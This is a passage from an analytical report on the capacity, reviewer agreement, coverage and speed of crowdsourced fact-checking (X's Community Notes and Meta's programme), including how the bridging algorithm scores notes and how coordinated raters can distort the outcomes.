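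The greater danger may be losing the most prolific authors. If the top 1% left and nobody replaced them, the programme would lose more than a third of its helpful notes. The study measured only the effect of a first note, so it can't show how someone who has written hundreds would respond if far fewer were published. It also doesn't show whether raters, who supply the judgements in the capacity formula, are leaving at a similar rate.

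### The effect on h, t and N

With six productive hours a day, the 1,000 reviewers in the earlier example reached 120,000 verdicts. If the queue contains only distressing material, h might fall to three hours, the daily average that Gauthier and colleagues found in their international sample. That would halve throughput to 60,000.

Turnover reduces the effective N. If moderators stay for two years on average and spend the first two months in training, one in 12 is in training at any time, and throughput falls to 55,000. The employer also has to hire 500 people a year to keep the team at 1,000. Making one in every 20 items a known test, to keep reviewers alert, would cut throughput further, to about 52,000.

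Cutting t from 60 seconds to 30 would in theory double that figure, but the mammography results give little support for using a quota to impose that speed. Those specialists sped up by about a quarter without missing more cancers, but they set their own pace and could slow down for difficult cases.

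## How many judgements a verdict needs

The last term in the capacity formula is r, the number of judgements per verdict. It depends on how often reviewers disagree and on whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### How often reviewers agree

Percentage agreement is misleadingly high when one answer is much more common than the others. In *AnimalFarm* (2026), two people labelled AI-generated images as hateful or not hateful and agreed on 96.0% of them. But one label was so common that chance alone would have produced about 91% agreement. Their score on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa on which 1 is perfect agreement, was only 0.562.

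The gap between raw agreement and kappa was even wider when Tonneau and colleagues asked three people to mark which tweets were scams. Raw agreement was above 97%, but Fleiss' kappa, the version for more than two reviewers, averaged 0.25 across languages. The reviewers agreed mostly because few tweets looked like scams to any of them.

Professional fact-checkers often disagree too. For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) hired three of them to research 207 news articles that Facebook's software had flagged. Asked whether each article was true, misleading or false, or whether they couldn't tell, all three gave the same answer for 49.3% of articles, and kappa was 0.38. They also scored each article's accuracy on a scale. The average correlation between two fact-checkers' scores was 0.62 overall, 0.69 for non-political articles and 0.56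 for political ones. After a trial round, the researchers discussed the disagreements with the fact-checkers and found that they came from reasoned differences of opinion rather than sloppy work.

More recent figures are similar. *@Grok Is This True?* reports 64.0% agreement among fact-checkers on 100 posts from X. In *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI news reporting, experts judging whether claims were true reached an alpha of 0.39. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and experts could reasonably differ over whether the evidence supported "most". Some of the disagreement probably came from oversights. A senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that experts had accepted but an AI judge had rejected, and found that 60% were wrong or ambiguous.

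Agreement on hate speech is only moderate, even among trained reviewers. Tonneau and colleagues had three native speakers apply Twitter's policy to each tweet and label it hateful, offensive or neutral. Kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.50 overall and ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. Written rules help somewhat. In *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025), people judging Arabic Facebook posts reached a kappa of 0.52 when they applied the company's standards and 0.37 when they used their own opinion.

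*Venire* (2024) cites two studies in which Reddit moderators judged the same comments. They disagreed on 23% of them in one study and 13% in the other. In *The Gray Area* (2026), Alipour, Phadke and colleagues examined five years of moderation logs from 24 Reddit communities, most of them political or controversial. Different moderators had made conflicting decisions in about one in seven cases, though almost half of these disputes involved a bot. Moderators don't revisit every decision, so they would probably have disagreed more often if two of them had judged every case.

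### When extra votes help

Majority voting works well when reviewers make mistakes independently of each other. If each reviewer is right 80% of the time, the chance that at least two out of three are right is:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

Now suppose that 10% of items fool every reviewer, perhaps because they are fakes whose origin nobody can trace, and that each reviewer is right on about 89% of the rest. Each reviewer's overall accuracy is still 80%, but adding votes cannot raise the verdicts' accuracy above 90%.

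| Reviewers voting | Accuracy if errors are independent | Accuracy if 10% of items fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 89.9% |

Going from five votes to nine removes about two-thirds of the remaining mistakes when errors are independent, but almost none when errors are shared.

A platform can't tell from agreement alone how much adding votes will help. Reviewers who are fooled by the same items produce worse verdicts as a group, yet two of them would agree on 82% of the items in this example, compared with 68% for two reviewers with independent errors.

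Platforms can also save judgements by asking for a third vote only when the first two differ. *AnimalFarm* used a third vote for the 4.0% of images on which its annotators disagreed, so each verdict took an average of 2.04 judgements. The reviewers with independent errors would disagree on 32% of items and need 2.32 judgements per verdict, but they would reach the same verdicts as if three people had judged every item. The 1,000 reviewers in the earlier example make 360,000 judgements a day, so they would reach about 155,000 verdicts a day instead of 120,000.

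### Crowds compared with experts

A group of laypeople may be able to replace an expert if their errors are mostly independent. Allen and colleagues tested this with 1,128 Americans recruited online. Each participant rated the accuracy of 20 of the 207 articles after seeing only the headline and opening sentence. The researchers averaged the ratings within groups that had equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

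When participants could see who had published the article, the average of eight ratings correlated at 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average score, which was not significantly lower than the 0.62 between individual fact-checkers. With 22 ratings, the correlation rose to 0.66. Each rating took 35.7 seconds on average, so ten ratings took about six minutes in total, while the fact-checkers could spend up to 30 minutes on an article. Individual participants were often wrong. The crowd also did worse on articles that divided the fact-checkers. With 26 raters, it correctly classified 74.2% of these articles, compared with 82.6% of those on which the fact-checkers were unanimous.

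The comparison slightly favours the crowd, because the average of three fact-checkers is easier to predict than the scores of one. *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments* (Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues, 2021) avoided this problem by testing how well each group predicted the ratings of one journalist who was not in the group. The study collected 54 lay ratings, split equally between liberals, moderates and conservatives, for each of 368 articles, which included most of those used by Allen and colleagues. One group of raters only read the article, a second also had to search for evidence and submit a link, and a third looked at up to four links that the second group had found.

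| What lay raters did | Raters needed to match one journalist | Two journalists | Three journalists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the article | 7.7 | more than 54 | more than 54 |
| Searched for evidence themselves | 3.4 | 7.1 | 15.2 |
| Looked at links others had found | 3.8 | 13.6 | more than 54 |

Resnick and colleagues explain these results with a simple model:

judgement = truth + group offset + individual noise

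The group offset is an error that members of a group share, for example because they lack the same expertise or have the same political bias. Averaging more ratings reduces individual noise but not the offset. People who looked at the same links agreed with each other more than those who searched alone, but large groups of them predicted the journalists' judgements less well. The researchers suspect that the shared links led people to make the same mistakes.

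Searching may not fully explain the better results. Only 28% of people assigned to search for evidence passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% of those who only read, so the searchers who remained may have been more conscientious. Among raters who searched, two liberals or between five and six conservatives could match one journalist. The liberals may have been better informed, or the journalists may have shared the liberals' bias.

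Crowds did less well in *Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021). Each day, the researchers sent popular new articles from low-quality news sites to fact-checkers and about 90 laypeople, and collected their answers within 72 hours of publication. Simple votes by random or politically balanced crowds matched the fact-checkers' most common answer less than 63% of the time, while an individual fact-checker matched the other fact-checkers' most common answer 72.8% of the time.

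In *A Modest Ox*, Sanderson and Tucker (2021), two members of the team, suggest reasons for the difference. Many articles in the study by Allen and colleagues were months or years old, so other sources had already established whether they were true. Some also came from mainstream outlets, whose articles laypeople judge more accurately. Resnick and colleagues used many of the same articles as Godel and colleagues, but collected ratings weeks or months after publication. Crowds may therefore be least reliable on new claims, for which a fast verdict would be most useful.

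### How the bridging algorithm combines ratings

Community Notes uses its bridging algorithm to keep one political camp's group offset from deciding which notes X publishes. The algorithm predicts every rating from five numbers:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

X first converts the ratings to numbers: 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. It then adjusts the numbers in the formula together until the formula's predictions fit the actual ratings as closely as possible. It repeats this calculation every hour.

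To estimate viewpoints, the algorithm places people on a line with zero at its midpoint, putting those who judge notes alike close together and those who judge them differently further apart. The predicted rating goes up when a rater and a note are on the same side of zero, because the product of their viewpoints is positive, and goes down when they are on opposite sides. The algorithm can then attribute one-sided support to a shared viewpoint and count only the remaining support as helpfulness.

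For example, suppose the overall mean is 0.3, all raters are equally lenient, and their viewpoints are either +1 or −1. Both camps give note A an average rating of 0.75, so its viewpoint is 0 and its helpfulness is 0.45. Note B gets an average of 0.95 from 90 raters in one camp and 0.15 from ten in the other. Its overall average is 0.87, well above note A's, but the formula gives it a viewpoint of 0.40 and a helpfulness of only 0.25.

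A note needs a helpfulness of at least 0.40 to be published, so note A qualifies and note B doesn't. A note's viewpoint must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must meet further requirements, such as a minimum number of ratings. X also runs several other scoring models, one of which, added in late 2025, can publish notes with fewer ratings.

One line may be too simple to describe how raters disagree. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted the formula to 212.9 million ratings, using two viewpoint numbers per person instead of one. Adding the second number improved predictions of ratings left out of the fitting, while a third added little. They interpret the first number as left or right politics and the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream media.

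They then looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically. X had published 71.5% of those with the least disagreement on the second line and 11.7% of those with the most. With that many ratings per note, a lack of reviewer time doesn't explain the difference. Adding the second line wouldn't by itself lead X to publish the rest, because their helpfulness scores were just as low in the two-line model. Andreou and Sirivianos leave open whether X should publish them.

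### Why notes with good ratings wait

The bridging algorithm makes it harder for notes with few ratings to reach 0.40. While fitting the formula, it applies a penalty that pulls each helpfulness score toward zero, which statisticians call shrinkage. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, shows that the penalty works as if every note started with 8.97 imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness, which real ratings gradually outweigh.

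The calculation uses residuals. A rating's residual is what remains after subtracting the overall mean, the rater's leniency and the effect of matching viewpoints. For a note with k ratings:

helpfulness = average residual × k / (k + 8.97)

To reach 0.40, the note therefore needs:

average residual ≥ 0.40 × (1 + 8.97/k)

The required average residual is about 0.76 with ten ratings, 0.47 with 50 and 0.44 with 100. A note whose residuals average 0.50 needs 36 ratings, and one whose residuals average 0.45 needs 72. If the overall mean is 0.3, as in the example above, even a note that every neutral rater finds helpful has an average residual of only 0.70, so it needs 12 ratings.

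Another "helpful" rating can even lower a note's score. A note with 50 ratings and an average residual of 0.472 scores just over 0.400. If the next "helpful" rating comes from a lenient rater who shares the note's viewpoint, that rating's residual may be only 0.25. The score then falls to about 0.398, below the threshold for first publication.

Laprevotte reconstructed X's main scoring model and found 529,847 unpublished notes that met all its main requirements except a helpfulness of 0.40. About a third of these (178,783) had an average residual of at least 0.40 and fell short only because of shrinkage. These notes would eventually pass if new ratings matched the old ones. But of those written at least 180 days before the end of the data, 44.3% received no further ratings from established raters after their first day, and 68.8% received none after three days.

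Some of these notes don't deserve publication, because a few good ratings can be luck. Suppose a mediocre note would have an average residual of 0.25 if everyone rated it, and individual ratings vary around that with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its average would be above 0.40 about 20% of the time after five ratings, and about 0.4% of the time after 50. Shrinkage prevents such early mistakes because a note with five ratings needs an average residual of 1.12, which is practically impossible when ratings go from 0 to 1.

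A demanding threshold also protects against partisan support. The penalty on helpfulness is five times as strong as the one on viewpoints, so when support could reflect either, the algorithm tends to attribute it to a shared viewpoint. The threshold also makes it harder for a few coordinated accounts to get a note published. But good notes have to wait for more ratings, and many appear only after most people have seen the post.

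### Publishing notes by precedent

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence X accepted for earlier notes. This rule uses the existing estimates of raters' leniency and viewpoints but doesn't calculate a helpfulness score with shrinkage. It divides raters into two camps by viewpoint and takes four measures from each: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of ratings, and the number of ratings from people far from the midpoint.

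A note must do at least as well on all eight measures as five notes that X has already published, whatever their topic. No note that X rejected may match or beat the new one on all eight. The note also needs support equal to at least about eight typical ratings. Finally, it must still pass with one strongly negative rating added to either camp.

Laprevotte tested the rule on 857,256 notes written between 10 November 2025 and 30 August 2026, using earlier notes as precedents. X had published 91,670 of the test notes. The rule chose 105,019, including 69,074 (75.4%) of the notes X had published and 35,945 others. If X used the rule alongside its existing system, it would publish 39.2% more notes from the same ratings. On notes that both systems published, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours and a mean of 9.3 hours. The mean is much higher because some notes had waited a very long time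 under X's system.

Laprevotte checked the additions' quality using ratings from people to whom X had shown notes at random. These raters are less likely to have sought out a topic they feel strongly about, and the rule hadn't used their ratings. Counting only "helpful" and "not helpful" ratings, 85.8% of those for the rule's additions were "helpful", compared with 86.5% for notes that only X published and 92.0% for notes that both published. The additions therefore did about as well as the notes that only X published, but worse than the 90.8% average for everything X published. This check measures whether people found the notes helpful, not whether they were accurate.

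Much of the quality depends on the hypothetical negative rating. Without that test, the rule would have added 139,019 notes, and the "helpful" share would have fallen to 82.7%. Lowering X's threshold from 0.40 to 0.31 would have added about as many notes as the full rule, but the notes that only the lower threshold added scored 3.4 percentage points below those that only the rule added. A looser version of the scoring model that X introduced in late 2025 did 2.1 points better than the rule on the same kind of comparison, so precedent may not be the best way to publish more notes.

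The replay can't show how earlier publication would affect the ratings that notes receive afterwards. The rule would make it easier for coordinated accounts to promote a note, though harder for them to suppress one. Of the additions published before their status was final, about a third no longer met the rule's requirements by the time it was. X could keep checking the additions until their status is final, as it already does for its own decisions. That would leave 22,351 additional notes, with a "helpful" share of 91.0%.

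## How much crowdsourced checking covers and how late it arrives

Laprevotte's precedent rule would let X publish more notes from the same ratings. How much that would help readers depends on how many misleading posts have a note at all and how many people see a post before its note appears.

### How many notes X and Meta publish

About one in ten Community Notes on X reaches the public. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) puts the share at 10.0% for notes from November 2022 to July 2024. *Better with Experience* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found about the same share among health notes up to October 2025, and Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard* gives 10.9% for a database of 2.2 million notes.

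Some lower figures describe narrower groups of notes. *More than 90% of X's Community Notes are never published* (Chopra, 2025) reports an analysis by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, in which the share of English notes that X published fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025, while the Spanish share rose from 3.6% to 7.1%. The analysis also gives a publication rate of 3.1%, but only for a single bot-like account that wrote more than 43,000 notes about cryptocurrency scams.

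Meta disclosed data in 2025 showing that the publication rate for crowdsourced checks on its platforms was about 6%. EFCSN (2025), a network of European fact-checking organisations, cites the data as evidence that the rate is low there too.

*Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* reports that 30.2% of the notes X displayed later disappeared, so only 7.0% of all notes appeared and stayed visible.

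An unpublished note isn't always a failure. Some contributors write notes to defend a post as accurate, and X never publishes these, though they still count towards the total. Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues (2025), in *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd*, also found that on about 62% of posts with notes, at least one contributor had said no note was needed, usually because the post was an opinion.

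Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026) report in *Community Notes Across Platforms* that contributors to X's programme submitted 59% more notes in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months. The total number of ratings barely changed, so ratings per note fell by 35%.

### How many misleading posts get a note

The share of posts that receive a published note differs from the share of notes that are published, because a misleading post can attract several notes and needs only one of them to be published. By July 2025, X had published a note on 10.5% of the 1.28 million posts in Razuvayevskaya and colleagues' data. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) found a share of 16.9% among 40,078 posts from spring 2023. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) cites 13.55% for a four-year period.

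Researchers can't count the misleading posts that nobody wrote a note on without a list of misleading posts compiled independently of the notes, and X's public data doesn't include one. Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact checking* used posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. On X, 20.5% of these posts had a note, compared with only 3.0% on Instagram.

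*The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025) began with two sets of 50 high-engagement posts on X. Visible notes appeared on 10% of the posts with false or harmful claims about Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024, and on just over 20% of those with false claims about who had tried to assassinate Donald Trump that July.

Their figures also show where notes got stuck. Coverage is the product of two shares:

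coverage = share of misleading posts with a proposed note × share of those posts that get a published note

Contributors proposed notes on about 55% of the hurricane posts, but X published one on only 18% of those. After the shooting, contributors proposed notes on about a third of the posts, and X published one on nearly two-thirds of those. More ratings might have helped most with the hurricane posts, while the main problem with the shooting posts was that too few people wrote notes. Both samples are small. With 50 posts, a measured share of 10% is compatible with a true share of about 4% to 21%.

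Coverage of all misleading posts is probably lower than these samples suggest, because popular posts and posts that fact-checkers have noticed are more likely to attract contributors. But AFP may choose more political claims than average, and raters often disagree about those.

Coverage is also low because X copies notes only to other posts with the same image or video, so a repeated text claim usually needs a new note. Arora and colleagues searched Bluesky, a smaller social network, for 340 text claims that had received helpful notes on X in one week of May 2026. They found 140 of the claims, in 916 matches between a claim and a post. In 48% of these matches, X's note was already public when the Bluesky post appeared.

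They then built software to attach existing notes to new posts, for an estimated $151 in model fees per million posts. The software found about 70% of the posts they already knew to match. In a separate test, 72.6% of the matches it proposed were correct. A person would still have to check each match, or more than a quarter of the reused notes would appear on the wrong posts. That check should take less time than researching the claim again.

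### How long a note takes

Published delays range from six hours to two weeks, mostly because researchers measure between different starting and ending points. The first part of the delay is the time before anyone writes a note, and the wait for ratings follows. *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found a median of 9.7 hours for the first part. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) found 10.4 hours for health posts.

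In *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) measured the full time from a post's publication to a visible note, for posts from October 2022 to June 2024. The table compares their result with the others.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Median | Mean | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post appears | Someone writes a note | 9.7 hours | not given | Zhang and colleagues |
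| Health post appears | Someone writes the first note | 10.4 hours | not given | Wu and colleagues |
| Someone writes the first note on a health post | First verdict, helpful or not | 7.2 hours | not given | Wu and colleagues |
| Someone writes a note | Note becomes helpful | 6.2 hours | 21.7 hours | Razuvayevskaya and colleagues |
| Post appears | First helpful note | 15.3 hours | 65.7 hours | Razuvayevskaya and colleagues |
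| Post appears | Helpful note, 2024–25 | 15.6 hours | not given | de la Fuente and colleagues |
| Post appears | Visible note, 2022–24 | 18.1 hours | 62.9 hours | Chuai and colleagues |

Misleading posts that get a note typically get it after 15 to 18 hours, and more than half of that time passes before anyone writes one. In the hurricane sample, the median delay was 46 hours.

Wack and colleagues cite an average of 26 hours for helpful notes to appear but don't say what starting point it uses. The starting point is probably when someone writes the note, since 26 hours is much closer to the 21.7-hour mean from that point than to the 65.7-hour mean for the whole period.

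The other figure is the 14-day average for 2025 in the analysis that Chopra describes, again without a stated starting point. It can't be the time from a note's writing to its first publication, because X locks a note's status after two weeks and almost every note would have to take that long to produce this average. The figure may include notes on very old posts, or it may measure the time until a note's status locks.

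People often dispute a post long before a note appears. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to find replies that disputed a post with reasons or evidence. On 1,841 misleading posts, the median wait for the first such reply was six minutes. The average post had about 70 of these replies by the time someone would typically write a note. The model didn't check whether the replies were right, so they can't replace a verdict, but they could alert contributors to a post hours earlier.

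### How much a late note can change

A note can affect only what happens after it appears:

reduction in total = share still to come × reduction after the note

If 80% of a post's views come before the note, and the note halves the remaining 20%, total views fall by 10%.

Studies of X support the halving for reposts, but not for views. Slaughter and colleagues compared each of 6,757 posts that had received a helpful note with a weighted average of similar posts whose proposed notes X never published. They set the weights to match the noted post's history of views, likes, replies and reposts before the note appeared. Over the next 48 hours, notes reduced new reposts by 46.1% and new views by 13.5%. Because much of the activity had happened before the notes appeared, they reduced total reposts by only 11.6% and total views by 5.5%.

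Notes may reduce views less because they mainly affect people who encounter a post through a long chain of reposts, while the author's followers still see it directly. Even a view with a note attached may do some harm, because seeing a false claim can make people more likely to believe it later.

Chuai and colleagues used a different comparison method and found larger effects. Notes reduced later reposts by 61.2% and total reposts over 36 hours by 14.9%. They also increased the odds of an author deleting the post by 94.3%. Neither study was a randomised experiment, so posts with and without published notes may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. But both teams checked for an effect before the notes appeared and found no sign of one.

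Notes reduce reposts much more when they appear quickly. In Slaughter and colleagues' data, the fastest quarter of notes appeared within 12 hours and reduced total reposts by 24.9%. The next quarter, at 12 to 23 hours, reduced them by 12.3%. Notes that took more than 47 hours had almost no effect on reposts, and views of the posts they were attached to grew 13.6% more than expected, perhaps because the notes drew attention to posts that people had stopped looking at.

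When a post receives a note, half of its reposts from the first 36 hours come within about 6.25 hours of posting. Chuai and colleagues estimate that if every note had appeared two hours after the post, total reposts would have fallen by 52.3% instead of 14.9%.

These effects apply only to posts that get a note. Suppose misleading posts all receive equal numbers of reposts, and 20.5% of them get a note, as in Indicator's sample from X. Chuai and colleagues' estimates then imply that notes would reduce their total reposts by about 3%. Doubling coverage would raise that to 6%, while publishing the same notes after two hours would raise it to nearly 11%. Slaughter and colleagues' estimate implies a reduction in views of only about 1% at current coverage. The true reductions could be larger if notes mostly go to the posts that spread furthest.

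### Which misleading posts go without a note

Raters tend to skip notes that take effort, and this affects which posts get one. Wack and colleagues studied 2,250 posts about vaccines on which contributors had proposed notes between January 2024 and June 2025. They asked 382 Americans how believable the claims were and how hard it would be to fact-check them. X had published a note on 6.9% of the posts. The share was 10.5% for posts whose claims looked easiest to check and 4.6% for the 22% of posts whose claims seemed both plausible and hard to check.

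Contributors wrote just as many notes on hard claims as on easier ones, but the notes on hard claims received fewer ratings. A post's leading note got about 6.5 fewer ratings for each extra point on a five-point difficulty scale. "Not helpful" ratings didn't increase. They probably would have if raters had disagreed with the notes, which suggests that many raters skipped them instead.

An AI fact-checking system found no evidence that hard claims were more often true, which might have explained why raters held back. Notes on hard claims also contained slightly fewer links, so part of the gap may reflect weaker notes. Two people who rated the difficulty of the same post barely agreed, and that kind of random error in the scores usually makes a relationship look weaker than it is.

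Many of the programme's notes are also on easy subjects. De la Fuente and colleagues analysed about 27,000 published notes and classed 48% of them as soft news, such as entertainment and lifestyle. Most notes on conspiracy theories dealt with fringe beliefs such as a flat earth. More politically influential claims, including the claim that the 2020 US presidential election was stolen, were less likely to get a note.

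De la Fuente and colleagues examined the 25 proposed notes on the 2024 US elections that had drawn the most votes. They judged 11 to be accurate and necessary, but X had published only two of those.

*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a similar failure during the Los Angeles mayoral election. An influencer posted screenshots of the Associated Press website while the agency was updating its ballot counts, and presented the changing totals as evidence of rigging against candidate Spencer Pratt. Elon Musk, who owns X, helped spread the allegations. The Associated Press, California's governor and law enforcement officials disputed them, and fact-checkers quickly published articles. People and AI accounts submitted notes, but none won enough support across viewpoints.

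X could publish more notes on such claims by requiring less agreement. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that this might reduce the trust that people across the political spectrum now seem to have in the programme. DiResta, who has supported the idea of Community Notes since 2022, also thinks the need for consensus gives notes legitimacy but blocks well-supported corrections on the most partisan subjects.

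### Meta's record in the 2026 midterms

The November 2026 US midterms were the first nationwide vote since Meta replaced its fact-checking partnerships there with Community Notes. *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians* (Mantzarlis, 2026) collected 6,519 helpful notes from Facebook, Instagram and Threads between 4 October and 3 November. About a quarter of them (1,669) concerned US politics.

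Some of these notes corrected politicians, whose posts Meta had not allowed its fact-checkers to flag. But many notes offered opinions or unnecessary context rather than fact-checks. Mantzarlis used a language model to identify the political notes and agreed with 90% of its decisions in a manual check.

Meta told Mantzarlis that it publishes an average of 240 notes a day. The rate on X is similar: 1,860 notes on posts from one week in May 2026 reached "helpful" status, or about 266 a day. X's figure is worldwide, while Meta's covers three platforms in the US only.

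Meta doesn't give outsiders access to unpublished notes, so they can't calculate what share of proposed election notes were published. They also don't know how many misleading election posts had no note. The earlier comparison with AFP's fact-checks suggests the number could be large. Some Instagram posts that AFP had debunked still had no note, including posts with false claims about voter fraud in New York City's mayoral election.

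In response to that comparison, Meta said it labels twice as many posts a day as it did under the US fact-checking programme, and its system needs time to develop. The comparison and Meta's claim can both be true, because volunteers and professional fact-checkers choose different posts. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, considers Community Notes inadequate as the only response to harmful misinformation, according to Full Fact's *Meta Oversight Board thinks Community Notes are inadequate as a standalone solution*.

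Advertisements on Meta's platforms can't receive notes, and Meta doesn't reduce the reach of posts that have them. When a note appears, Meta notifies some people who had already reposted the post, commented on it or requested a note. This helps when notes arrive late, but Meta doesn't notify people who only viewed the post.

### Speed and reach of professional fact-checkers

Professional fact-checkers aren't clearly faster than the crowd. Razuvayevskaya and colleagues cite research in which professional checks take up to four days on average, compared with the 65.7-hour mean for helpful notes. Individual cases vary a lot, and in Los Angeles the professionals published their checks while every note was still pending.

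Professional fact-checkers may well produce more verdicts. The rough estimate of 3,000 checks a day worldwide is about six times the number of notes that X and Meta publish together. But far fewer people may see each check than each note, which appears directly below the post. Chuai and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which more than half of US adults had never visited a fact-checking website, and surveys in which half of US adults, and 70% of Republicans, considered fact-checkers biased.

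Crowds also rely on professional fact-checkers. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), as cited by Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, estimates that about 33% of notes cite at least one fact-checking source. A volunteer who finds an existing fact-check can write a note without investigating the claim from scratch. If more fact-checking organisations close, volunteers will have to do more of the research themselves, and the hard claims that raters already tend to skip may become even less likely to get a note.

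## How manipulation distorts and uses up review

Some people want a review system to reach the wrong verdict, or no verdict at all. They can submit false judgements that change the verdict on an item. They can also submit so many worthless items or false reports that reviewers have less time for real ones.

### A coordinated minority in a simulation

False judgements are hard to measure on a live platform because nobody knows what raters intend or which notes deserve publication. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) therefore simulated both in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. They created 20,000 notes, each with a true helpfulness and a viewpoint, and 10,750 raters, each with a viewpoint and a degree of leniency. They then generated about 92 ratings per note and ran X's public scoring code on them. They chose settings that reproduced the mix of ratings on X, where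 59.6% are "helpful" and 37.4% "not helpful".

Even with only honest raters, the algorithm failed to publish roughly 30% to 40% of the truly helpful notes in the larger simulation. It missed only 1.3% in a smaller test where 2,000 raters each rated all 2,000 notes, so most of the notes missed in the larger simulation probably had too few ratings.

The researchers then made some raters dishonest, so that they voted down helpful notes from one side of the viewpoint line and otherwise behaved normally. The algorithm began to miss more of the targeted notes once about 5% of raters were dishonest, and it missed all of them at about 20%. Notes from the other side were unaffected. Across the conditions tested, between 5% and 19% of raters had to be dishonest to suppress 90% of the targeted notes. Fewer were needed when raters were polarised or chose which notes to rate by viewpoint.

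When only about 12% of raters dishonestly voted down every helpful note, the algorithm published no helpful notes, even though those raters weren't coordinating. X's code includes a filter that discards the ratings of people who match the final outcome less than two-thirds of the time. The filter worked while dishonest raters were rare, but beyond about 12% they changed the outcomes themselves, so it no longer discarded their ratings.

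These results show what the scoring formula would do if such raters existed, but not how many there are on X. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues counted 605,000 monthly contributors, so 5% to 20% of them would be 30,000 to 121,000 accounts. The simulation also makes manipulation look easier than it is, because it assumes that dishonest raters can always tell which notes are truly helpful and don't have to pass any account checks.

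Another assumption has the opposite effect. The simulation assigned raters to notes at random, while real raters choose what to rate. A small group that concentrates on a few posts can supply a large share of the ratings there, even if it makes up far less than 5% of all raters.

### How a few very active raters affect the outcome

In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) analysed about 184 million ratings from 1.3 million people on X and found that 20% of raters already gave about 80% of the ratings. The most active raters were also the most polarised, judging by how they rated notes on posts from Democratic and Republican accounts. They tended to keep rating notes on posts by the same accounts.

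The researchers reran X's algorithm without the most active raters. When they removed ten people, 4,587 of 152,565 helpful notes (3%) lost that status, and 7,768 notes that X had rated not helpful also changed status. They then removed 10,000 people, less than 1% of raters. Of the notes rated "not helpful" in either the original run or this one, only 69% had that status in both.

The result shows that thousands of verdicts depend on ten volunteers, who could quit. It doesn't show that they were dishonest, because removing anyone's ratings can push a borderline note below the threshold, and the team didn't test removing the same number of ratings at random.

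Verdicts can also change after publication. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* found that 30.2% of displayed notes later disappeared. Between the four hours before a note appeared and the four hours after, ratings rose by 89.5% on notes that later disappeared and by 17.3% on those that stayed. People who usually agreed with the note's writer became more supportive, while those who usually disagreed became more negative. The bridging algorithm treats that pattern as a sign of partisan support, so a note can lose its status even as its average rating improves.

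The usual opponents gave only 7.9% of the ratings in this period. When the researchers reran the algorithm without the ratings these opponents gave after publication, scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared. That is weak evidence of manipulation, because removing critics raises a note's score whether or not the critics are right. The data can't distinguish between individual bias, ordinary partisan disagreement and coordination.

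This instability also uses up reviewer time. Contributors in the dataset gave about 801 ratings for every note that X displayed, but about 1,147 for every note that stayed up.

### Documented cases

Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes what may be the first documented case of systematic political manipulation of the programme. Five accounts worked together during the 2024 UK election to remove notes from 84 posts by Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and other Conservative accounts. They voted down 97% of the corrective notes on those posts, and an unusually high share of the notes that had been visible disappeared. Indicator couldn't establish who was behind the accounts.

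Five accounts may have had an effect, but Indicator's figures don't prove that the accounts caused the removals. Notes on political posts and posts by influential users disappear more often anyway, and a prime minister's election posts attract many other partisan raters. Some of the group's objections to the notes were correct.

The evidence from other campaigns is thinner. ActiveFence's *Hijacking Community Notes* examined 156 posts that promoted a Russian propaganda network and had notes attached. About 12% of the notes supported the propaganda, and more than half of those showed signs of coordination. The sample is small, and ActiveFence sells protection against such campaigns. Meta told its Oversight Board that it had not detected coordinated gaming of its own programme, though this does not rule out campaigns that evaded detection.

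Notes can also fail without a manipulation campaign, as they did in the Los Angeles mayoral election. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) examined 60 notes on 29 posts claiming that Spencer Pratt had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The posts had about 25 million views. Fifty-one of the notes correctly debunked the claim, but none appeared. Most had plenty of ratings, so ordinary partisan rating may be enough to explain the failure.

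### Defences against false judgements and their cost

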